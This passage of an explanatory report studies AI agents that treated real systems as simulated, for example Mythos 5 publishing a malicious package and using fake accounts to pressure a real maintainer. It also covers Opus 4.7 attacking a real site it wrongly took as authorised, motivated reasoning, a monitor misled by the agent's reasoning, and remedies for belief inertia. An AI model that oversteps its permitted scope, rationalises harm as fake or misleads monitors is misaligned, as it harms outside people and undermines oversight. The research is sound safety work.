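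One passage from the Mythos 5 run supports both accounts. At action 81, the agent wrote that the package registry's protection against automated sign-ups "smells like the REAL internet". At its next step, it reasoned that uploading its package to the real registry would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then concluded with fair confidence that the internet was simulated. According to Anthropic's July account, the agent based this on not recognising the organisations that had issued the websites' security certificates and on the systems' clocks giving the year as 2026.

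The certificates were genuine and the date was correct. The date probably looked wrong because most of the agent's training text predated 2026, an example of a prior from training distorting how an agent reads an observation. The agent never seriously reconsidered its conclusion. When automated security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

### The same evidence, in and out of context

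Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the run, without the preceding history, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. In its reasoning during the original run, the agent clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet for only three actions, or 1% of the total. It treated the outputs as part of the simulation for 72% of its actions and didn't address the question for 27%.

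These figures show that the model could recognise signs of the real internet, but they don't prove that its reasoning was biased. Two copies of a model can both update correctly and still give opposite answers if they start from different priors. Suppose the prompt justifies a probability of 0.99 that everything is simulated, and a particular output is twice as probable on the real internet. A copy that sees only this output and starts from even odds should give "real" a probability of 0.67. The agent in the run starts from odds of 99 to 1 for "simulated", so it should move to 49.5 to 1 and still give "simulated" a probability of 0.98.

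The copies also answered a direct question, whereas the researchers searched the agent's reasoning for unprompted remarks. This difference matters less than it might seem, because even excluding the 27% of actions where the agent ignored the question of whether the internet was real, it treated fewer than 2% of the outputs as evidence of the real internet.

The premise that the internet was simulated becomes a weaker excuse as evidence against it accumulates. If the outputs were independent and each doubled the odds that the internet was real, seven would outweigh a 0.99 prior that it was simulated, and this run had nearly 1,900 actions. But a good enough replica would make every output look real, so repeated signs of realism might add little, like repeated readings from a stuck sensor.

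Still, an agent that defends its premise in this way has to assume a very unusual simulation. The prompt made it likely that the agent was in an ordinary exercise with a few fictional machines, but not that somebody had built a working copy of much of the internet. Suppose there was a 1% chance that somebody had left the connection open by mistake and a 0.1% chance that somebody had built such a copy. Once the agent has seen things that only these two possibilities explain, a mistake is ten times as likely as a copy. These probabilities are invented, but the premise alone doesn't justify near-certainty that the internet was simulated.

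### How the agent's answers changed

Anthropic also paused the Mythos 5 run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the agent committed to publishing the package, around action 70, about 88% of the sampled answers acknowledged this possibility. The share was then about 60% until action 170, fell to about 15% by action 250, and was near zero when the package went public.

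Mythos 5 became less worried as signs of the real internet accumulated, even though copies of the same model judged most of these outputs, seen in isolation, to be real. An agent that gave its premise too much weight but otherwise followed the evidence should have slowly become more worried. The fall in worry is therefore stronger evidence of bias than the comparison with isolated outputs.

The answers also depended on how the program stored the history, because it replaced earlier text with a summary whenever a run became too long for the model's context. Acknowledgement fell to almost nothing after the first summary, then rose to about 40% after the second. The summaries gave the agent no new information about the world, so the wording of its history must have affected its stated belief.

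When the model admitted to some risk, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and asserted that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 1–2% or less when challenged. Under Bayes' rule, a drop from 5% to 1–2% would require an observation about three to five times as probable in a simulation as in reality, but the model had received only a question.

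Two smaller effects were in the same direction. The model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read, compared with 13% otherwise. It was also less likely to acknowledge harm just after a dangerous action than after a harmless one (13% against 17%), though this difference could be noise. The wording of a question can affect a language model's answer, so neither result shows that the model was hiding a settled belief.

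Anthropic looked for such a hidden belief in the model's internal activity. One tool turns this activity into short written explanations. At 44 of the 234 actions where the agent's reasoning explicitly mentioned a simulation, the explanations suggested that the environment was real. A second tool measures how closely the activity resembles the model's usual activity before a given word. Signs of words such as "probably" appeared at 11.6% of positions in sentences about a simulation and 8.2% in comparable sentences. But the first tool can produce unfounded explanations, and the difference measured by the second is small. Anthropic calls the results inconclusive on their own and found no evidence that the model knew it was reasoning dishonestly.

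### Evidence that changed statements but not actions

The next experiment tested whether the agent's actions depended on its belief. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 at action 58, before it had done any harm, and at action 67, when it was about to commit to publishing the package. The researchers edited the latest output, or added one, to make the environment look more real or more simulated, then let the model continue for five turns.

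At action 67, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 11% of runs without signs of a real environment and 88% of runs with them. But it took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of runs whatever evidence it received. At action 58, it did so in 74% to 89% of runs, with no significant difference between conditions.

The agent seems to revise its belief and then act as before, though the 88% probably overstates the revision, because a model that has moved from a 1% to a 5% chance that its target is real may write that it might be real. When the researchers asked directly about harm before the model had committed to the plan, 17% of answers acknowledged possible effects on real people or systems after the realistic evidence, compared with 10% after the original evidence and 3% after the fake-looking evidence. These figures combine both starting points and have wide uncertainty.

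Even a small chance of real harm should sometimes change what an agent does. If an agent thinks there is a 5% chance that its target is real, the expected harm of continuing exceeds the expected benefit whenever attacking a real target would do more than 19 times as much harm as attacking a simulated one would do good. Solving one more test exercise is worth very little compared with the harm of attacking outside companies, so an agent with that belief should have stopped, or at least checked. Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its environment was real.

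A much clearer message did change the model's behavior. When the researchers added a line to the latest output stating that the machine the model had reached was on the public internet and wasn't a replica, the model never published the package by its original route. In 22% of runs, however, it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

### Reminders that lose their force

The agent also did not stick to an instruction unrelated to whether the internet was real. Anthropic inserted a user message stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope, then measured how often Mythos 5 stopped what it was doing.

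| Turns between the reminder and the next action | Runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The reminder was just as valid after three turns as when it arrived, and the model could still read it. Most of the loss came after a single turn. The researchers suspect a momentum effect, in which a model continues partly because it has already continued. They saw the same pattern in the research model and Opus 4.7.

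The experiment's design may have added to this effect. If the researchers inserted the reminder into the recorded history, the later turns presumably showed the agent breaking the rule without any objection. The model might then have treated its own actions as evidence that the rule didn't apply. To check this, an experimenter could include only permitted work in the turns after the reminder. If the model still stopped only 40% of the time after three such turns, distance alone would explain the loss.

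### Overweighted prior, motivated reasoning or indifference?

Three explanations fit parts of this behaviour. The model may have given too much weight to its prior, in this case the statement that it had no internet access. It may have used motivated reasoning, adopting whichever belief allowed the task to continue. Or it may have been indifferent, so that its actions didn't depend on whether the target was real.

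| Result for Mythos 5 | Overweighted prior | Motivated reasoning | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged risk fell as the run went on | Against | For | Neutral |
| Estimated risk fell when researchers challenged it | Against | For | Neutral |
| Realistic evidence changed statements but not actions | Weakly against | Neutral | For |
| A clear notice stopped the original route | For | Neutral | Against |

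Overweighting alone can't explain why the stated risk fell without evidence for a simulation. The agent also can't have been completely indifferent, because the clear notice worked. Anthropic did find five places where the agent noted that its next step would work whether the internet was real or simulated, but none involved a harmful action.

The results best fit an agent that continued as long as it could describe its target as simulated. It could still do so when the evidence was ambiguous, so it noted the evidence and went on. The clear notice ruled out that description for one route, and in some runs the agent looked for another route that it could call simulated. This interpretation combines motivated reasoning with a bad rule for acting under uncertainty. Nobody has yet tested it by telling the agent that its target has, for example, a 50% or 90% chance of being real.

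The experiments also have general weaknesses. Language models graded most of the answers and actions, and the researchers couldn't check all the grades by hand. In the longer continuations, a Claude model made up the results of the agent's commands, and these results may not have resembled what real systems would return. The restarted models had the earlier part of the run in their context, including any harmful steps. Comparisons between conditions are more reliable than any single percentage, because grading errors should affect both conditions similarly.

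### The research model's investigation

Unlike Mythos 5, the internal research model investigated whether the internet was real, spending roughly 50,000 tokens on tests after its original target shut down automatically. Some of the evidence was confusing because the security certificates were authentic, but a well-known public file store was missing and some replies arrived implausibly fast.

The model treated 31% of this evidence as a sign of the real internet, 38% as a sign of a simulation and 24% as ambiguous, and took no position on the rest. A separate copy that saw the pieces one at a time judged 66% of them to be signs of the real internet. The prompt's premise could explain some of this gap too, and perhaps more of it than with Mythos 5, because the evidence was mixed.

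When Anthropic replayed the investigation, the model concluded "simulation" 75% of the time, so the original mistake wasn't a fluke. When the researchers later asked about its reasoning, the model conceded at least some bias in every answer. It conceded the bias fully in 60% of answers and also changed its conclusion to "real" in 28%. However, the question in the published example described the bias in detail, and a model that tends to agree with users might concede it anyway.

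In the original run, the model eventually recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped. The July account described this as an encouraging sign about newer models. But when Anthropic restarted the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs.

| Change at the point where the model had stopped | Runs in which it backed off |
|---|---|
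| None | 5.5% |
| Company details made to look fake | 0% |
| Reasoning begins with a neutral statement | 14% |
| Reasoning begins with a statement that the internet is simulated | 0% |
| Reasoning begins with a statement that the target is real | 100% |

The last three rows used prefilling, in which researchers write the beginning of the model's reasoning and the model continues from there. Even a neutral opening raised the rate from 5.5% to 14%, so 14% is the fairer baseline for the other two. Stating that the target was real still has a very large effect compared with that baseline.

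This model therefore acted correctly once its reasoning included a clear statement that the target was real. It had trouble reaching that conclusion from the company's name. Prefilling may overstate how well the model's actions follow its beliefs, because a model tends to continue consistently from a sentence that appears to be its own. It also skips the step that failed, because the researchers supplied the conclusion the model should have drawn.

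A 5.5% rate of stopping within ten actions could lead to very different outcomes over a long run. If the model had a fresh 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time and within 500 about 94%. If the same reasoning kept leading it to the same decision, it might never stop. Anthropic couldn't determine which was more likely.

The researchers also tried showing the model only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. It interpreted this correctly and never attacked the targets, but always began searching for other targets that might be simulated. It worked better to change the instructions to say that the model could end the task without penalty if a fault had made success impossible. When restarted at the point where it found its target gone, the model then gave up within four turns every time. When restarted at the point where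 it had deliberated about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in 40% of runs.

In the first of these tests, the agent could stop, so it had little reason to look for a new target, and a false belief about the internet was less likely to matter. The result also suggests that pressure to finish the task contributed to the bias. It is weaker evidence about the bias itself, because an agent may quit an impossible exercise without deciding whether the internet is real.

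### An agent that was wrong about permission

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It noticed that it had reached a real website with real users. When Anthropic asked at various points during the attack whether the target was a real operating company, the model answered "yes" 89% of the time. But when asked whether it had authorisation, it answered "yes" 75% of the time and never "no".

Its reasons were that the site was reachable from the exercise network and shared a name with the fictional target. When the researchers asked it to assign probabilities to three explanations, it gave on average 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% to a system built for the exercise and 25% to an unrelated real company. It therefore put the chance that it was attacking an outsider at about one in four. Yet in replays of key moments, it questioned who owned the system or whether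 it had permission only 1.5% of the time.

Evidence about permission affected its actions far more than evidence that the company was real.

| Added evidence | Runs in which it used the real site | Runs in which it changed data, scanned or tried to bypass a login |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
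| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

The registration record matched what Opus 4.7 already believed, and the agent's actions depended on a different hidden fact, so an experimenter who tested only the record could wrongly conclude that the agent ignored evidence. The agent also did not use some of what it knew. When the researchers asked who had granted permission and whether that permission covered a real company's system, the agent conceded in every answer that it did not.

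The early Opus 4.6 model made a similar assumption. It never described the environment as simulated in its reasoning, but it treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning steps and questioned this in only 1%. The four incidents therefore didn't all come from a belief that the internet was fake. Anthropic hasn't studied this run in the same depth.

### The monitor accepted the same premise

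Written reasoning can also mislead a reader. Anthropic tested a language-model monitor that reviews records of agents' completed work. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the agent's repeated statements that everything was simulated led it to classify the activity as permitted. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the messages, commands and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

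The monitor would probably have missed the research model's incident if the agent hadn't noticed the harm it caused and written it down. Hiding an agent's reasoning from a monitor therefore isn't a general solution, because honest reasoning can supply facts that are missing from the rest of the record. New monitors that look for attempts to leave a test environment reliably caught these behaviours, and the filters that ship with released models would have ended the three main incidents early.

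### Do newer models behave better?

To see how common this behaviour is, Anthropic built simulated exercises whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. It used another model to run each exercise and try to provoke bad behaviour, with 150 runs for each model tested. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious code or deceiving a person, in 82% of runs. The newer Opus 5 did so in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

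In every harmful run, the agent's reasoning treated something about the situation as fake. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as fake. In the other 24%, the agent accepted that the computer systems were real but assumed that the people were bots or actors. These assumptions were correct, because the exercises were simulations. The high rates therefore show that the agent was willing to do harmful things in what it took to be a simulation, but not that it would mistake a real system for a fake one.

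A second set of tests used ordinary programming tasks that agents couldn't complete without trying to get past the limits of their test environment. Mythos 5 tried in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. In its summary, Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its released models in all the replications, but its chart shows the older Sonnet 4.6 at 70% in this test.

The company also created 12 scenarios to provoke biased reasoning and ran each one five times per model. Another model scored the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, Opus 5 about 1.7 and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6. Scores have generally improved over time, and several older models scored worse than Mythos 5, but Mythos 5 scored worse than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, which averaged about 2.4. The scores also cover more than mistaken beliefs, since an agent could score badly for reinterpreting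 a rule it had understood.

### What training may have contributed

Mythos 5 could have learned to suspect simulations because many of its training environments were simulations. Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement-learning episodes, the agent justified reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour by saying that the website or application was fake. Most of these cases occurred in computer tasks where faults made the intended solution unavailable. In one example, the agent used a colleague's payment card without clear authorisation and justified this by saying that it was in a test environment.

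The agent was right about those environments. "This is simulated" is a very accurate prior during such training, and nothing penalises an agent for relying on it too much. If the agent then reaches the real internet, it still strongly assumes that it is in a simulation and has little experience of the consequences of being wrong. The company suggests that, for this reason, models may lean towards "simulation" whenever they are uncertain, but it hasn't shown that this tendency caused the Mythos 5 incident.

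Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to have made biased reasoning more common. A classifier looked for milder cases, in which a model recognised a rule, argued its way around it and broke it. It flagged 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in training, 1.7% in the middle and 2.0% late. Anthropic concludes that its training environments don't directly encourage the behaviour. But the classifier can flag only cases where the model writes that it has noticed the rule, so the rate would also fall if the model simply stopped mentioning rules.

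There is better evidence that training can reduce the bias. The company took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it with extra tasks meant to teach it where to stop. In some of these, a legitimate obstacle made the task impossible, and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. The average bias score was 5.2 when the two versions split. It fell to 2.8 with the extra tasks and to 4.1 in the final Mythos 5, which trained without them.

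Anthropic had left early versions of these tasks out of the final Mythos 5, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now calls that decision a mistake. The experiment is useful because both models started from the same point, but it measured behaviour in simulated scenarios. It doesn't show whether the model with extra training would interpret ambiguous evidence more accurately or give up sooner.

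### The UK incident

A separate incident provides a partial check on these findings. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran security exercises in which it had deliberately given the agents internet access. It ran the challenge 122 times with several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the Mythos 5 actions came from 9 of the model's 43 runs.

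In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and AISI (2026) reports no real-world harm. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control of Rogue Hacker AIs* quotes the agent as at first calling real-world harm "completely off the table". The agent then wavered over whether it was in a simulation, wrote that "the consequences are genuine", and continued.

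According to a passage from AISI's technical report that Willison quotes on his weblog, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. The agent appears to have revised its belief without changing its actions, but a single sentence in a long record may not reflect what the model believed when it chose its next action.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) later examined the behaviour in simulated copies of the exercise. Mythos 5 frequently gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, so the problem isn't specific to Anthropic's training.

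Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that the attack rate didn't fall when AISI's researchers stated clearly that the target was a real person outside the exercise. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's earlier reconstruction, in which a clear notice about the real internet stopped the original attack completely. Timing may explain some of the difference, because Anthropic added its notice before the agent committed to its plan. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in the UK case, recognising harm early reduced attacks, but the agent almost never stopped once an attack had begun. The agents in AISI's simulated copies may also have had some reason to disbelieve the notice, since no real person was involved.

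Newer models again did better. In replays from one point in the UK run, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time and three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. XenoSpectrum notes that Anthropic suggests better training as a possible cause, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test.

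Recognising a test can therefore raise or lower the measured rate. An agent may behave recklessly because it thinks nothing is real, or carefully because it thinks somebody is watching, so a simulated test alone can't establish what it would do on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

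### Independent review

Anthropic trained the models, chose which experiments to run and graded most of the results with its own models. In its September assessment, the company acknowledges a training mistake and is more critical than in the July account, so the assessment doesn't read as a simple defence. Outsiders can still check only part of it, because Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript but not most of the evidence about the research model and Opus 4.7.

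The evaluation organisation METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents. Anthropic says the agreement gives METR wide access to transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. In late October, XenoSpectrum still listed METR's independent review as forthcoming. METR published a report on 5 November, but it concerned Anthropic's internal research and was separate from the investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

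METR's earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) isn't a substitute. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes relied solely on Anthropic's August risk report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though they report that the company made no redactions.

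## Trials of remedies: what makes agents revise their beliefs

Researchers have tried to help agents notice observations that conflict with their beliefs, revise those beliefs, and act on the revisions. Some remedies address more than one of these steps. Tests of a remedy need to include false observations as well as accurate ones, because an agent could pass a test with only accurate observations by always believing the last thing it read.

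### Writing down the expectation

Wang and colleagues built Estimate-Verify-Update (EVU) to counter belief inertia, mainly by helping an agent notice the conflict. After each observation, the language model writes three short texts before choosing its next action. In the knife example, they might read as follows.

| Step | What the model writes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | What it expected its last action to show | "I expected an empty table." |
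| Verify | Whether the observation fits | "The table has a knife on it, which contradicts this." |
| Update | A new description of the situation | "I am at the table. The knife is here." |

The new description replaces much of the transcript in the next prompt. Wang and colleagues used the method with prompted agents. They also trained agents to write these descriptions, using fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

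The printed formula for the first step doesn't match its purpose. If B is the previous description, a the last action and o the new observation, the estimate E is a text that the model π draws from

E ~ π( · | B, a, o )

Wang and colleagues say the agent makes the estimate before processing the observation, but the observation, o, is one of the estimate's inputs. The prompt has the same problem, because it asks what the agent expected only after the observation has arrived. A model that has already read about the knife can write that it expected a knife, so there is no conflict to notice. A developer could prevent this by having the model write its estimate before the environment responds.

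The probe results suggest that it may matter whether the estimate is written with the observation. Wang and colleagues ran their belief probe after each step on the cases of neglect they had collected earlier. The belief started out wrong, moved towards the truth after the estimate, became correct after the verification, and improved most after the update. In ordinary agents, the expectation formed after the action had made the belief worse, and an estimate written without the observation has no obvious reason to do better.

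Wang and colleagues conclude that the update accounts for most of the improvement. That is plausible, but after the update the prompt contains the model's own statement that there is a knife, so a probe about the knife should give the right answer. They also chose these cases because an ordinary agent had failed on them, so a different agent would probably do better even if its method were no better.

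Comparisons with two simpler methods are more informative. In one method, the model wrote the new description directly, and in the other, it repeated the observation first. EVU completed more tasks than either, so its estimate and verification steps probably help.

### How much the method helps

Wang and colleagues tested EVU on ALFWorld, on ScienceWorld (a text game of school science experiments) and on VirtualHome (simulated household activities). EVU raised the success rate in all 54 comparisons, by about 3 percentage points on average for prompted agents and 10 for trained ones. The table shows some of the smallest and largest gains.

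| Agent | Tasks | Without EVU | With EVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, ReAct | ALFWorld, familiar | 55.7% | 56.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no written reasoning | ScienceWorld, familiar | 47.0% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, PPO | ScienceWorld, familiar | 37.0% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO | VirtualHome, unfamiliar | 19.4% | 36.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned | ScienceWorld, unfamiliar | 13.7% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | ALFWorld, familiar | 83.6% | 85.7% |

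The first gain is one task out of 140. The PPO gain is about 39 tasks out of 151, far too many to be due to chance. Prompted agents that otherwise wrote no reasoning gained about 5.7 points on average, while ReAct agents, which already write reasoning, gained about 1.9. Part of the benefit may therefore come from writing any reasoning at all.

Generating more text doesn't by itself explain EVU's gain. On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded 49.8% of the time with EVU and 46.3% when Wang and colleagues had it reflect repeatedly, even though reflection used more tokens. It succeeded 47.6% of the time with plain ReAct, so the extra reflection may have lowered its success rate.

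The shorter history is a more serious alternative explanation. MEM1, a method that compresses the history without comparing expectations with observations, scored 67.1% on familiar ScienceWorld tasks and 64.9% on unfamiliar ones. EVU scored 70.9% and 70.8%, which match the scores of the GRPO-trained Qwen2.5-3B agent with EVU. Without EVU, that agent scored 49.7% and 52.8%. If MEM1 used the same model and training, compression alone would account for about four fifths of EVU's improvement on familiar tasks and two thirds on unfamiliar ones.

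All these environments return accurate observations, so the trials don't show how EVU handles false ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that noisy or ambiguous feedback could make the agent's beliefs unstable. The verification step might well detect a conflict between a false observation and a correct belief, but it has no rule for deciding which is wrong. If the model accepted the observation, the error would go into the new description, and much of the evidence against it would disappear from the prompt.

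### Surprise detection

Agents trained from scratch can't write down their expectations, but some learn to predict observations, and from these predictions they can calculate how surprising an observation is:

surprise = −log P(o | b, a)

Here b is the belief and a is the last action. If an agent in the tiger problem has a belief of 0.97 in "left", a "left" reading has a surprise of 0.19 and a "right" reading has a surprise of 1.77. A single "right" reading means little, since the agent should expect one about 17% of the time. A detector therefore has to add up surprises over many readings, and its designer has to choose when it raises an alarm.

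Suppose the tiger stays put, the agent is sure where it is, and the detector counts contradicting readings in batches of 20. A working sensor produces an average of 3 contradicting readings per batch. If the tiger is on the left, the broken sensor that reports "left" 60% of the time produces an average of 8.

| Contradicting readings needed for an alarm | False alarms with a working sensor | Batches in which it detects the broken sensor |
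|---|---|---|
| 6 of 20 | 6.7% | 87% |
| 7 of 20 | 2.2% | 75% |
| 8 of 20 | 0.6% | 58% |

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more faults. With a threshold of 7, a working sensor sets off a false alarm about once in 900 readings. At that rate, false alarms do little harm if the agent responds by listening a few more times, but not if it responds by shutting down a factory.

The detector also needs more readings than a single game usually provides. An agent playing the tiger game well takes fewer than three readings on average before it opens a door, so the detector would have to combine readings from many games. The combined readings could reveal a broken sensor, but not a tiger that moved once.

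An alarm indicates that something is wrong with the agent's assumptions, but not what. About 17 of the next 20 readings will contradict the belief whether the tiger has moved or someone has reversed the sensor.

These figures come from calculations that assume the agent knows its sensor's normal error rate, not from experiments with trained agents. A trained network has to learn that rate, and its predictions are likely to be worst in unfamiliar situations, where an alarm matters most. An agent trained only on reward may make no predictions, so the remedy for policy confounding, varied training experience, may be a more practical way to keep it responsive to its observations.

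### Outlier-robust updating

Another approach limits how far any one reading can move the belief. Suppose an agent estimates a number, its prediction and its sensor both have a variance of 1, and it normally moves its estimate halfway from the prediction to the reading. The difference between the reading and the prediction should then have a standard deviation of 1.41, so a difference above 4.24, or three standard deviations, is suspicious. The agent might ignore such readings, or treat them as if they differed from the prediction by only 4.24.

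The table compares these rules in two cases, both starting from a prediction of 0. In the first, a single false reading of 10 arrives. In the second, the true value jumps to 10 and all later readings are exactly 10.

| Rule | Error after the false reading | Error one reading after the jump | Error four readings after the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary update | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.6 |
| Limit the difference to 4.24 | 2.1 | 7.9 | 1.8 |
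| Ignore differences above 4.24 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Ignoring outliers completely protects the agent from the false reading but leaves it permanently wrong after the jump. With Gaussian errors, this method also discards about one good reading in 370. Limiting the difference is a compromise, since the agent still recovers from the jump, but more slowly.

An agent can also recover if it becomes less certain whenever it ignores a reading. If the variance of its prediction grows by 0.5 each time, it will ignore 19 readings with a value of 10 before accepting one. If the variance grew faster, the agent would recover sooner but also accept more false readings.

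Sun and Zheng's defence against altered observations, which rules out states the agent couldn't have reached, is similar to these rules and has been tested. It did well against false observations, but the attackers changed only what the agent saw, not the environment. A fair trial would include both false readings and real jumps in the state, without telling the agent which to expect.

### Bayesian updating outside the language model

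Developers can use a separate program, rather than the language model, to update beliefs. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) uses a program that applies the standard POMDP update and gives the model only the resulting probabilities, not the history of actions and observations. For example, the model might receive a probability of 0.97 for "left" and then choose an action.

They tested the engine with GPT-4o on the tiger problem, in 40 games that gave the agent one reading before its first choice. One comparison agent saw only the latest observation, and another kept its own written description of its belief. Both opened a door immediately in every game and found the prize 80% of the time. The agent with the engine took another 1.45 readings on average and found the prize 95% of the time. The best strategy would take about 1.7 extra readings and find it 97% of the time,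 so GPT-4o used the probabilities well.

The size of the gain is uncertain. In a separate run of 25 games with the same settings, the agent succeeded only 84% of the time. Chattopadhayay and Halder write that the engine's average return was the only one whose confidence interval excluded zero, but the interval they report, −4.4 to 8.2, includes zero.

The abstract lists six comparison methods, ten variations of the design and a replication with an open-weight model. Because of the cost, only two of the comparison methods and three of the variations were run, and the replication was not. One of the missing variations, which gives the engine a wrong starting prior, would have been the most relevant test of whether agents recover from a mistaken belief.

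In the tiger problem, 15% of sensor readings are wrong, but the engine was given this error rate, so it could weight each reading correctly. No test used a sensor with a higher error rate than the one the engine was given.

A developer must supply the complete list of states, the starting probabilities, the transition function and the observation function. If any of these is wrong, the engine can produce the same misplaced confidence as the ideal Bayesian agent with a broken sensor. The language model would receive only the near-certain probabilities, because the engine does not pass on the history containing the contradicting readings.

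The engine records a warning if an observation had a probability of exactly zero, but the tiger sensor can't trigger it because either reading is possible wherever the tiger is. A surprise detector running alongside the engine could catch this fault. Off-belief learning reduces a related risk by starting from safer assumptions about how a partner behaves.

### Rules that evidence can overturn

*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that learns how its environment works instead of receiving a complete model in advance. The system keeps a list of rules of the form "if condition C holds and the agent does A, then Y will happen", such as "if the agent is holding the blue key and uses it on the door, the door will open".

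When an outcome contradicts a prediction, the system proposes one or more rules that would explain it. It tests these rules on later observations or through deliberate experiments, using criteria for success fixed beforehand. In environments with many episodes, a rule needs support from at least two episodes and two different sets of objects before it can influence predictions or plans. The outcome that prompted the rule doesn't count as support. The system can later narrow, suspend or retire a rule if it meets counterexamples.

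The clearest test of revision used MiniGrid, a grid world with a locked door, three keys and a box to lift. After episode 20, a different key opened the door, without announcement. The comparison agent had the same language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, but couldn't use learned rules.

| What the task requires | No learned rules: before / after the change | EvoBelief: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Find the right key | 48% / 50% | 83% / 78% |
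| Also drop the key and close the door before lifting the box | 0% / 0% | 62% / 95% |
| Also use the door a second time, empty-handed | 2% / 0% | 78% / 82% |

The last two tasks were designed to contradict the language model's expectations within a limit of 24 steps, so the first task is a fairer comparison. EvoBelief still did much better on that task, and its success rate fell only slightly after the change.

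In one run, the blue-key rule worked until episode 20 and then failed in episodes 21 and 22. The system discarded the old evidence, began succeeding again in episode 24, and confirmed a green-key rule in episode 26. Without experiments, success on the two harder tasks fell from 79% to 0.4%, because no rule received enough independent support.

EvoBelief also helped on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, where the rules didn't change. Without a memory of past episodes, it raised the success rate from 43% to 66% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 45% to 76% with GPT-5.4. Its advantage over WorldEvolver, another system that learns about its environment, was smaller when both had such a memory. With GPT-5.4, EvoBelief scored 77% and WorldEvolver 72%, a difference that could be due to chance.

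Misleading observations caused more trouble. In a pilot experiment with plants, the system found the correct rule for which nutrients make a seed grow, then dropped it because nothing grew in one patch of soil. That patch had no seed in it, but the system couldn't see this. The pilot agent completed none of its six tasks. Wang, Yuan and colleagues then required the system to plant a seed and wait before treating a lack of growth as evidence. The revised agent completed 75% of the standard tasks and 83% of the harder ones.

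In another experiment, agents had to work out a law relating a crystal's properties to a reactor's frequency. EvoBelief completed 10 of 12 standard tasks and 7 of 12 harder ones, while the other methods completed none. EvoBelief failed all five tasks that had random background noise in the relevant readings.

These failures point to a weakness in counting counterexamples. In the MiniGrid run, two failures in separate episodes were enough for the system to discard the old evidence. If one observation in ten were false and the system tested a correct rule once per episode, it would have about a 61% chance of seeing at least two false counterexamples within 20 episodes. Wang, Yuan and colleagues recognise that environments with random effects need statistical tests, and leave these to future work.

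It is also unclear how much protection the requirement for independent support provides. Removing it barely changed success in MiniGrid (68% against 70%), where the same action in the same state always has the same result. The requirement most needs testing where observations are unreliable, because it might help more there.

The system starts without rules, but for each environment developers must build an interface that turns observations into objects and properties and defines the possible experiments. If the interface omits a property that matters, such as whether the soil contains a seed, the system can't include it in a rule. It may then reject a correct rule or learn a false one, much like a Bayesian agent whose hypotheses don't include the true one.

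### Training that targets belief errors

Developers can also change how reinforcement learning assigns credit, so that an agent gets better at gathering and using evidence itself. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, studied agents that ask questions to find a hidden answer. They measure how far a belief b is from the true answer s* by

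Ψ(b) = −log b(s*)

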